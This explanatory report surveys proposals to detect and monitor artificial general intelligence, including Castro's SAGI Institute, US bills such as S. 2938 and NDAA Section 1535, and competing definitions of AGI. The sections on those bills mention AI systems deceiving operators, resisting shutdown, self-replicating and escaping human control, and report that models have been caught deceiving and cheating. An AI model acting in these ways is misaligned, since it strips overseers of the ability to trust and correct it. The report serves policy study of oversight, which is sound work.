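# Proposals for a National Institute to Search for Artificial General Intelligence and Monitor Advanced Machine Intelligence

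## What is the proposed institute, and what is it meant to solve?

A national institute to search for artificial general intelligence is a proposed public body that would establish whether a machine has reached general intelligence and tell governments and the public if one had. Daniel Castro proposed the best-known version, the Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute, in *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios* in December 2023. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. He modeled the institute on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which scientists have looked since the 1950s for signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the universe.

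### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do, but definitions differ. *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to software that matches or exceeds human ability on most cognitive tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* requires AGI to equal or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that proves hard theorems and writes good software but misreads simple pictures might meet the first definition but would fail the second. An institute responsible for announcing AGI could therefore do so years earlier or later depending on which definition it adopted.

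*Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* (Omaar, 2023) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which would apply to a machine that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". Since September 2026, federal agencies have also used "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI, under an order President Trump signed to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) contrasts the new label with the phrase's original meaning. A federal document about Super Intelligence may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot, while "superintelligence", written as one lower-case word, keeps Bostrom's sense.

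A developer is an organisation that trains AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Many evaluations test for particular dangers. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a federal centre that would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, for deception or power-seeking, and for potential use as weapons. Castro's institute would examine the same models to determine whether any of them is generally intelligent, which is a broader property and harder to define.

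### The proposal

Castro's article followed the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI research, which he attributes to fear. ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024) dates the article to December 2023. On 6 December, Omaar, a senior policy analyst at ITIF, put the same idea to senators. Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) describes SETI as a model that nobody had yet invoked for AI, so the two texts probably appeared close together.

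Castro gives the institute four tasks. It would build agreement among researchers on:

- the signs of AGI
- how to test for it
- what levels of it to distinguish
- what researchers should do if they ever identify it

A sign is something a machine does that would count as evidence of general intelligence, and a test is a procedure for checking that evidence under controlled conditions. Levels allow for the possibility that general intelligence arrives gradually. The last task would be to write a post-detection protocol, which sets out in advance who checks a positive finding, whom they tell and what happens next.

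In Omaar's slightly more concrete version, staff would develop benchmarks to determine whether a system has reached AGI, identify when (if ever) anyone builds such a system, and prepare a response plan that specifies whom to notify and how. The institute might also bring computer scientists together with neuroscientists and ethicists. Omaar contrasts the SAGI Institute, which would only detect AGI and raise the alarm, with the "AI Safety Project" that Lewis Ho of DeepMind and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. That project would have large computing resources, engineers and access to models to speed up technical safety research. Castro likewise presents the institute as no substitute for safety research or for the ordinary regulation of products such as self-driving cars.

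Companies and universities could voluntarily commit to cooperating with the institute, and AI researchers could report their results to it. The institute would act as a global clearinghouse for evidence of AGI. Whistleblowers could report researchers who were hiding results. Castro also thinks the arrangement would spare private firms from writing the tests and protocols themselves.

That last point is stronger than the article suggests. A developer that writes its own test for AGI has a stake in the result, since claiming success may attract investors and denying it may keep regulators away. An outside body could at least set the test before anyone knew who would pass. But voluntary reporting is weakest when a developer has something to hide, and of the channels Castro lists, only whistleblowers would provide information against a developer's wishes.

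### Castro's argument

Castro begins by noting that many experts doubt AGI is near, and that many who do expect it think safety methods will contain the hazards. But enough prominent people have warned of catastrophe that policymakers feel they have to act. The first danger in the article is therefore that frightened lawmakers will hold back useful AI to guard against a machine nobody has built. This worry fits ITIF's mission of promoting policies that accelerate innovation. *The Sky Is Not Falling*, an ITIF press release from March 2023, gave the Center for Data Innovation's response to the idea of a pause, which was to speed up AI development instead.

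Omaar made the comparison with aliens in June 2023, shortly after AI researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Omaar replied that the same logic would oblige governments to prepare for an alien invasion. Astronomers have reasonable grounds to think that intelligent life exists elsewhere, and Stephen Hawking warned that advanced aliens might come as conquerors. Yet nations still explore space, and no government restricts the development of better spacecraft for fear of meeting a hostile species. Omaar concluded that governments should not slow AI on equally speculative grounds.

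Castro kept the comparison but drew a different lesson from it. In his account, hostile aliens and hostile superintelligence are both hypothetical, unprovable and potentially catastrophic, and both have believers, sceptics and agnostics. Scientists responded to the possibility of aliens by looking for them. In the middle of the Cold War, they worked out where and how to search and designed experiments. The effort led in 1984 to the SETI Institute, which began with money from NASA and private donors. Castro wants to respond to AGI in the same way, with a search instead of restrictions.

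Deciding what evidence would settle the matter, and then looking for it, is a sensible response to a possibility that nobody can put odds on. The comparison with aliens is a much poorer guide to whether restrictions make sense. A government can do almost nothing to change the chances of an alien visit, but it can slow, license or stop the training of AI models. The lack of rules against aliens is therefore no evidence that rules on AI would be foolish. "Unprovable" also describes AGI badly, because developers are trying to build it and a success would prove it possible. Progress since 2023 has cast doubt on Castro's assumption that AGI is distant.

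The search would also differ in practice. Astronomers scan an enormous sky for a signal that may not exist, whereas AGI, if it comes, will probably come from one of a fairly small number of well-known developers. That makes it easier to know where to look, but some of those developers may have commercial or military reasons to conceal or exaggerate what they find.

Castro also considers existing proposals inadequate, including one for an AI safety panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued for such a panel in the Financial Times in 2023. Castro objects that AGI research is far less mature than climate research and that experts agree on little, so a panel would struggle to give clear or timely advice.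 Omaar adds that it might reach a "brittle consensus in a thin research environment" and that politics could influence its findings.

The same objection applies to the SAGI Institute, whose tasks consist of building agreement in the same thin field. Castro could answer, though he does not spell this out, that agreeing on a measurement is easier than agreeing on a forecast. Two researchers who disagree about whether AGI will arrive in three years or thirty can still agree on a test for it. How much easier this is depends on whether they can define AGI, and the difference between CSET's wording and the commission's suggests that even a definition would take work.

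Castro also criticizes the idea of an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He argues that the model unfairly equates AI with nuclear weapons and would probably lead to heavy restrictions on developing and using AI. This argument will mostly persuade readers who already think such restrictions are premature. More generally, Castro objects that both bodies would monitor and manage the safety of AGI before anyone knows whether AGI is possible. His own institute would first monitor for AGI's existence, with safety management to follow.

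He also expects the institute to help with rivalry between states. The United States and China would keep competing, but joint research on how to identify AGI would give them a common understanding of whether it had arrived. As a precedent, he cites a 1977 NASA report on the need for international cooperation in SETI research.

The article ends by presenting the institute as a compromise that should satisfy both believers in AGI and sceptics. Castro argues that AGI will go on attracting believers even if it is a "perpetual mirage". Early SETI researchers hoped for quick results and then settled in for a long search. There was early optimism about AI too. In 1960, the pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within twenty years.

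Sceptics could easily accept the proposal, since it would cost them some money and restrict nothing. Believers have more reason to resist it. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024), who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that any system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve and copy itself at a "terrifying rate". He also holds that nobody has a reliable way to control such a system. On that view, a warning issued when AGI arrives would come too late. Castro's scheme leaves no time to act between AGI and superintelligence, because he uses the two words for the same thing. The third of his tasks could help with this. If the institute defined several levels and reported when models reached each one, people who fear the final level would get some warning. The article does not develop the idea.

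### What the proposal leaves open

Castro does not specify a budget, a host agency, or what would happen if a developer declined to cooperate. ITIF's 2024 report on 28 concerns about AI repeats the recommendation without adding these details. It classifies the institute under "AI-specific nonregulatory policies", a category whose examples are research funding and support for industry standards, so ITIF evidently had in mind a body without the power to compel developers to provide information.

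It is also unclear whether the institute would be part of government. Castro calls on "policymakers and researchers" to establish it, and its model, the SETI Institute, is a nonprofit organisation that a government grant helped to start, as Omaar told the senators. The proposal would allow for a grant-funded charity, a federal agency or an international organisation. A charity could receive a whistleblower's report but could not itself give the whistleblower legal protection. An American agency could have legal powers over American developers if Congress granted them, but a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to send it results, which would make the hoped-for global clearinghouse harder to achieve. An international organisation would suit the clearinghouse better, but it would need the agreement of the rival governments whose mistrust it was supposed to ease. Some later bills in Congress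 address the question of powers more directly.

### Watching for AGI and building it

A public institute that looks for AGI is different from a state project to build it, though the two are easy to confuse. The clearest American example of a project to build AGI is the first recommendation in the November 2024 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which gives orders top priority under the national system of defence priorities. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General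 Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president, urged several such programmes in parallel, including a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area.

Critics of the commission's plan disagreed about what was wrong with it. Tegmark called a race to AGI a "suicide race" and wanted the country to build narrower tools. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, objected to the plan's secrecy but not its goal, and preferred an open, civilian effort modelled on the Apollo programme. By their figures, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product a year, which would be about $100 billion a year in today's economy. Castro doesn't call for spending on that scale, because an institute that only monitors AI doesn't need to train a frontier model.

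The two functions are also hard to combine in one institute. A programme meant to reach AGI first has a motive to declare success early or, if it is secret, never to declare it. Either way, rival states and the public would have good reason to doubt its findings. However, large public spending on AI need not involve AGI. The Genesis Mission, for example, uses AI to speed up scientific work across 278 projects. Federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

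China has state-backed institutes that openly aim to build AGI. According to CSET, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020, has AGI as its sole mission, and its director, Zhu Songchun, has likened the project to "two bombs, one satellite", China's Mao-era nuclear and space programme. The Special Competitive Studies Project counts BIGAI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as national AGI programmes. Observers differ on how far the central government shares the aim. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning, whereas *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), from the consultancy Sinolytics, notes that China has not officially made it a national goal. These accounts can both be right, since a government may pursue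 a goal it has not formally announced.

CSET notes that BIGAI has chosen not to pursue very large language models, and CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes state-funded work on AI that learns by acting in real surroundings, with the city of Wuhan as the test bed. A monitoring institute that followed only the largest language models could miss AGI if it came from one of these other approaches. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* recommends that the US government support alternative approaches to general AI and examine Chinese research more closely. Only the second recommendation resembles what Castro proposed.

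## Which bills and laws would have a government watch for general intelligence?

Congress has passed one law that requires officials to follow progress towards AGI, and it gives the task to the Pentagon. Several bills would go further, and one of them would compel developers to submit their largest models to federal testers. None would create a dedicated detection body like the one Castro proposed, but their drafters had to decide questions that Castro left open, such as which agency would monitor progress and what would happen to a developer that refused to cooperate.

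Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, although its sponsor can introduce it again. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

The law is Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual act that sets defence policy. It took effect on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI legislation. It gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to establish the steering committee. The committee has two co-chairs, the deputy defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs' vice chairman. The other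 members include the deputy heads of the armed services, four under secretaries and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The secretary may add members, but the law reserves no seat for an independent scientist.

The committee must analyse where AI is heading over several time horizons and which technologies could lead to AGI. The law lists frontier models, "world models" (which learn to simulate their surroundings), software agents, chips that imitate the brain, cognitive science and computing infrastructure. This breadth is sensible because some Chinese institutes are pursuing AGI by routes other than large language models. The committee must also assess how adversaries may come to use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop defences against such uses.

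It must also write a policy for how the Pentagon evaluates, adopts and governs AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, up to and including AGI, and it must work out how AI would affect commanders' authority and how people could override the AI.

Section 1535 does not require the committee to decide whether a particular system has reached AGI, and the committee cannot demand information from developers. The Pentagon buys AI from some of them and could negotiate for access in its contracts, but the section gives it no additional leverage.

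Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, had proposed almost the same body, called the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, on 31 July 2025 in *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025). His bill never left the Senate Armed Services Committee as a separate measure, but the body in the final defence act has the same co-chairs, reporting deadline and end date, and nearly the same members. Most of the changes weaken the focus on AGI.

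Rounds defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". This is a fairly low bar, because "potential" could cover a system that has not yet shown the ability. The enacted version uses the term AGI repeatedly but never defines it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses a description from IBM, which requires a system to match people "across any task". The committee could adopt Rounds's standard, IBM's or one of its own, and its conclusions about how close AGI is would depend on its choice.

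Congress also changed the subject of two duties. Rounds wanted the committee to study the military implications of AGI and write a strategy for adopting it. In the enacted text, both duties concern "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence", which covers chatbots already on sale, so the committee could fulfil a good part of its mandate without discussing AGI. Congress added the material on human override and a requirement to meet at least once every three months. It dropped Rounds's suggestion that the committee consider loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments to pay for AGI.

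Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public evidence as of 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had established the committee on time or held its first meeting. They add that this is not necessarily a bad sign, since the department is not required to announce either step. The same act requires briefings to Congress from a different Pentagon team, which will assess AI models, within 30 days of each major milestone, but it sets no such requirement for the committee. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked the secretary for a staff briefing on plans for the committee, with a suggested focus on competition with China.

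Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could succeed or fail. A deadline for reporting to Congress may force a busy department to plan for something it would otherwise neglect, and the Pentagon has used such committees before to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. But the law provides no dedicated staff or money. The committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due, and its senior members may pass the work to subordinates who have less power to settle disagreements. The report could end up doing little more than meeting the law's requirements.

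The deputy secretary must send the report to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The rest may go in a classified annex. The committee itself lasts until 31 December 2027, but it has no deliverable in its last eleven months. If anything in the report points to AGI within a few years, Congress would have to extend the committee or find another body to keep watching.

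*Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office whose head sits on the committee, but left its mission and programmes unchanged. The committee's report on AGI may therefore come partly from a "Super Intelligence" office that deals mainly with ordinary AI, which could confuse readers.

### Compulsory testing at the Department of Energy

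Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a much stronger measure on 29 September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the secretary of energy 90 days to start an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has long experience with classified technical work. Blumenthal told Axios, in *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, that he wanted a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties.

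The bill applies to any system whose training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. This threshold lets officials identify the largest models before anyone has tested them. The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The need for approval protects developers from a sudden extension of the rules, but it would also slow the government's response if someone found a way to build an equally capable system with less computing.

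Developers above the threshold would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the department their code, training data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and details of how they built the system. This goes well beyond the transparency reports that, as Basumallik and colleagues note, California and New York require from frontier developers. A company that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit in the text.

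The duty to participate begins when a developer takes steps towards a training run. This matters for detection because a company might use its most capable model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Castro's institute would learn of such a model only if the company or a whistleblower chose to report it, while under S. 2938 the department could ask the company about it.

Under the bill, a developer that participated in the programme and supplied information could release a model whatever its test results. If the department found that a model was dangerous, it would tell the developer and recommend ways of containing it, but it would need new legislation to keep the model off the market. Supporters can therefore present the programme, in line with the bill's stated purpose, as a way to collect evidence before Congress decides on permanent rules. It would still burden companies,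 which would have to trust the department with their most valuable secrets, and the bill contains no specific rules for protecting them.

Most of the testing would concern "adverse AI incidents", which include attempts by a system to deceive its operators, threats to infrastructure, the possible use of a model as a weapon, and loss of control. The bill's definition of loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Taken literally, this includes a chatbot that ignores a request to answer in French. Without a narrower working definition, the department's data on loss of control would consist mostly of ordinary software faults.

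The programme would also have to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach "artificial superintelligence", escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. A system is superintelligent under the bill if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals.
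- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The requirement on human performance is almost the same as Rounds's definition of AGI. Superintelligence as the senators define it is therefore roughly AGI that can also work autonomously for long periods and has some capacity to improve itself, which falls far short of Bostrom's definition. If the Department of Energy reported that superintelligence was close, other researchers might call the same machine AGI.

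The definition is useful in that testers can measure how long a system works without help and how it compares with people on a wide range of tasks. Self-modification is harder to measure because "potentially" and "plausibly" leave so much to judgement, and testers would have to argue that a system meets the closing phrase about risks to humanity. Two competent teams could agree on every test score and still disagree on whether a model met the definition.

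If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the programme would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Officials would prepare that option for Congress to consider, but the bill does not authorise the government to seize a company. S. 2938 would require the department to assess whether systems were approaching the threshold, so its timing is better than that of Castro's scheme and partly addresses Tegmark's worry about a late warning.

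The reporting schedule is slow given that worry. The secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. The plan would cover trends in capability, including the ability to automate AI development, and would propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. But the bill does not require anyone to alert Congress at once if a test produces an alarming result, or to publish anything, and the programme would offer "standardized and classified" testing. Hawley told Axios that the law would leave both Congress and "the American people" better informed, though how much the public learned would depend on what Congress chose to release.

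The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. Another tracker, LegisLetter, showed the bill still in committee in June (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). A later House bill would create a similar but narrower programme at the National Nuclear Security Administration to carry out nuclear evaluations. FYI's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) dates that bill's introduction to July 2026.

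### Self-awareness and self-improvement

Two House proposals would have NIST, the federal standards agency, watch for particular properties that people associate with a dangerous general intelligence.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, worries that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives. According to his office's summary, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, his bill would authorise federal research grants and a programme at NIST. Researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and goals of their own, and to prevent these properties from emerging. Sherman developed the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The summary gives no bill number and mentions no power to compel developers. It also gives no exact sum, but Sherman suggests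 "a few million", which he contrasts with the trillions that the country spends on defence.

Sherman argues that public funding is needed because companies have little commercial interest in this research. His claim that "virtually no research" on the problem exists is overstated, since the same summary cites researchers who have caught models deceiving and cheating. But the incentive problem is real, because a company that found signs of independent goals in its product would have to decide whether to publish a finding that could delay the product's release.

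Self-awareness is a doubtful thing for a government to monitor, because a machine could do nearly all human cognitive work without being conscious, and a fairly limited one could resist shutdown. Sherman made the idea somewhat more concrete in June 2026 with an amendment to a House bill, apparently the defence act for fiscal 2027. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would widen a definition to include systems with "indicator properties" of self-awareness and ambition. One indicator is a system's ability to maintain and use an internal model of itself over time. Others are deception in pursuit of uncontrollable goals, recursive self-improvement and the avoidance of shutdown.

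Evaluators can test whether a model tries to avoid shutdown, but there is no accepted test for "self referencing consciousness", which also appears in the amendment. Sherman's other *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), from the same day, would state Congress's opinion that the government should work with frontier companies on controlling these properties, without creating a programme.

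Representative George Whitesides, also a California Democrat, chose a more measurable target. The U.S. House's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would require NIST to assess trends in what AI systems can do, including their ability to conduct AI research autonomously. NIST already tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements. The bill would let it sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to build the model. The disclosure could include the company's own metrics and an estimate of how much of the work the AI did without human review. Each evaluation would have to test whether the new model could carry out AI research by itself.

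This bill addresses the step that Tegmark fears most, in which a capable machine speeds up work on its successor, though it does not mention AGI. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 open letter. Whitesides says Washington is "flying blind" on how quickly people are handing AI development to machines. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, co-leads the bill.

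The bill's weakness is that it relies on voluntary agreements. A developer that disliked the disclosure clause could decline to sign, and NIST would then be unable to test its model under an agreement. The government might then know less about the companies that automate most heavily. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10180, with the status "introduced".

### A coordination hub and a committee of Congress

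Other proposals assume that knowledge about advanced AI will be scattered across agencies and must be brought together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) came out of a September 2025 roundtable at the Capitol with about 80 participants from government, research and industry. One of its six policy options is a hub that would borrow from the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States created after the attacks of September 2001 to combine intelligence from separate agencies.

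The hub would collect threat reports, analyse emerging risks, and help agencies plan for emergencies and rehearse their responses in war games. It would not set standards, test models or direct AI development. Separate options cover testing and the exchange of information with developers. For that exchange, the federation suggests secure channels through which companies could report incidents and worrying behaviour without fear of "unclear or punitive responses".

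That approach is nearly the opposite of a fine of $1 million a day. Companies may speak more freely to an office that cannot punish them, but the office would learn only what they choose to share. The hub could fill some of the gaps with information from intelligence agencies, which Castro's institute could not do unless it were part of the government. Intelligence would be especially valuable for tracking work in China, where American law cannot compel laboratories to cooperate.

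Roundtable participants also thought that the risks would grow gradually with reasoning ability and autonomy, and that existing benchmarks were a poor guide to them. This is a problem for any body that waits for AGI to arrive. The Federation of American Scientists therefore suggests practical signposts, such as the ability to automate much of research and development, or to operate alone for long periods. These could fit Castro's plan to distinguish levels of AGI, but not his plan to announce a single moment of arrival.

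The options are ideas for discussion, and the federation notes that participants do not necessarily endorse them. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute co-hosted the event and paid for the report. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu attended.

The White House has since created a task force that overlaps with the hub. The Super Intelligence Force, whose name refers to all AI, had adopted a charter by mid-October 2026 (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws 2026) describes a plan under which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Clayton's office includes the National Counterterrorism Center, so the administration's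 structure is similar to the federation's. But a president can dissolve a task force as easily as create one, whereas a hub established by statute would outlast a change of administration.

In November 2026 the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, proposed that Congress instead form a joint select committee on AI, a temporary panel of members from both the House and the Senate. Its article, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, argues that the threat from automated AI research and development is serious and urgent enough for decisive action.

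Such a panel could consider the whole of a subject that Congress now splits between committees. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Commerce Committee and Rounds's to Armed Services, although both concern machines that match people at most tasks. The panel would also have the authority to write legislation. It couldn't test models, so it would need evidence from developers, outside researchers or a body such as CAISSI, the federal centre at NIST that evaluates frontier models.

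Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a bipartisan commission that would include people from outside government. She cites as precedents the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. A commission could recruit the technical experts that a committee of legislators lacks. But it would disband once it had worked out what government should do about AI, so neither it nor a temporary committee would provide the years of continuous observation that a search for AGI implies.

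### How the proposals compare with the SAGI Institute

Over about a year, concern in Washington became more specific. Rounds wrote about AGI in July 2025. By late 2026, Whitesides and the Center for American Progress were both focusing on AI that conducts AI research, an ability that also appears in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and among the federation's signposts. This is probably the most promising target for a monitoring body, because people can agree on how to measure it while disagreeing about what general intelligence is, and because it directly affects how much time would remain after a warning.

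Castro's recent advice is closer to the mainstream than his 2023 article. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), he urges lawmakers to support CAISSI and spend more on safety research, and warns against a coalition of left and right that would favour pauses and expansive regulation. He would probably see the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, with its compulsory testing and nationalisation option, as a product of that coalition. The bill is the only measure in the table below that would give a watcher the legal power to find an AGI that its developer wanted to hide.

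| Proposal | Who would watch | For what | Powers over developers | Who would receive the findings | End date and status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGI Institute (Castro, 2023) | A new institute, public or private | Whether anyone has built AGI | None; voluntary reports and whistleblowers | Those named in a response plan | No end date; a think-tank proposal |
| Section 1535 | Senior Pentagon officials | Paths to AGI and adversaries' pursuit of it | None | Congress and, in part, the public, by 31 January 2027 | Ends 31 December 2027; in force, with no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee had met |
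| S. 2604 (Rounds) | Senior Pentagon officials | The same, with a definition of AGI | None | Congress and, in part, the public | Would end 31 December 2027; overtaken by Section 1535 |
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Department of Energy | Dangerous behaviour and the approach of superintelligence | Compulsory participation; a ban on release and fines of at least $1 million a day for refusal | Congress, at least yearly; developers receive their own results | Would end after seven years; in committee at last report (June 2026) |
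| AI Research and Threat Assessment Act (Sherman) | NIST and grant-funded researchers | Self-awareness, self-preservation and independent goals | None in the sponsor's summary | Not specified in the summary | No end date or bill number in the summary |
| H.R. 10180 (Whitesides) | NIST | AI that can conduct AI research | Disclosure as a condition of voluntary testing | NIST | No end date; introduced |
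| Coordination hub (Federation of American Scientists) | A new office serving the whole government | Emerging risks from advanced AI | None | Federal agencies | No end date; one of six options for discussion |
| Joint select committee (Center for American Progress) | Members of both houses of Congress | Dangers of automated AI research | Would depend on the resolution that created it | Congress | Temporary; a think-tank proposal |

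## How could anyone tell that a machine is generally intelligent?

To test whether a machine has reached AGI, an institute must first decide which tasks count, which people to compare the machine with and how to run the test. The bills in Congress leave nearly all of this open. Rounds's bill and S. 2938 both compare machines with people on most tasks, but neither names the tasks or the people. Researchers have proposed more exact rules since 2023, but the same machine can pass under one rule and fail under another.

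### Definitions and their scoring rules

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A government could use economic data to check whether a machine met this definition, but the data would miss a capable machine that laws or cautious employers kept out of the workplace. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, raised this objection when they reviewed nine earlier definitions. They also rejected Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because language models could already pass some versions of it and the test often shows only how easily people are fooled.

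Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that grades a system on how well it performs and how widely. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th. A system that outperforms everyone is a superintelligence. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini as Emerging and listed no system at any higher level of general ability. They called the ratings approximate because nobody had assembled a standard set of tasks.

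Morris and colleagues use the scheme to compare older definitions. They match several to the Competent level but place the one in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. Each level's standard applies only to "most" cognitive tasks, so a system could fail badly at a third of them and still qualify.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used a percentage instead of levels. In their definition, an AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results. It yields ten areas of ability:

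- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each area contributes up to ten points, and 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories. The co-authors include Tegmark, Schmidt and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who disagree about much else in AI but agreed on this definition.

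Critics quickly objected to adding up the areas. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an average lets exceptional strength in one area hide a total lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by requiring full marks. But few well-educated adults would get full marks on such a long series of tests, so an institute would be tempted to accept less. If it accepted 90 percent, a machine that could not form lasting memories but had perfect scores in the other nine areas would count as AGI.

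The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, spent five years developing nine AI Capability Indicators for policymakers. Each is a five-level scale of progress towards full human equivalence. Two of them, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover physical skills, which the other schemes leave out. A machine that could do every desk job but couldn't fold a shirt might count as an AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues and still fall short of human equivalence on the OECD's scales. The OECD's ratings also go out of date quickly. *From PISA to AI*, an article on the project, describes them as a beta version that did not yet reflect the systems of 2025, and promises an update in early 2026.

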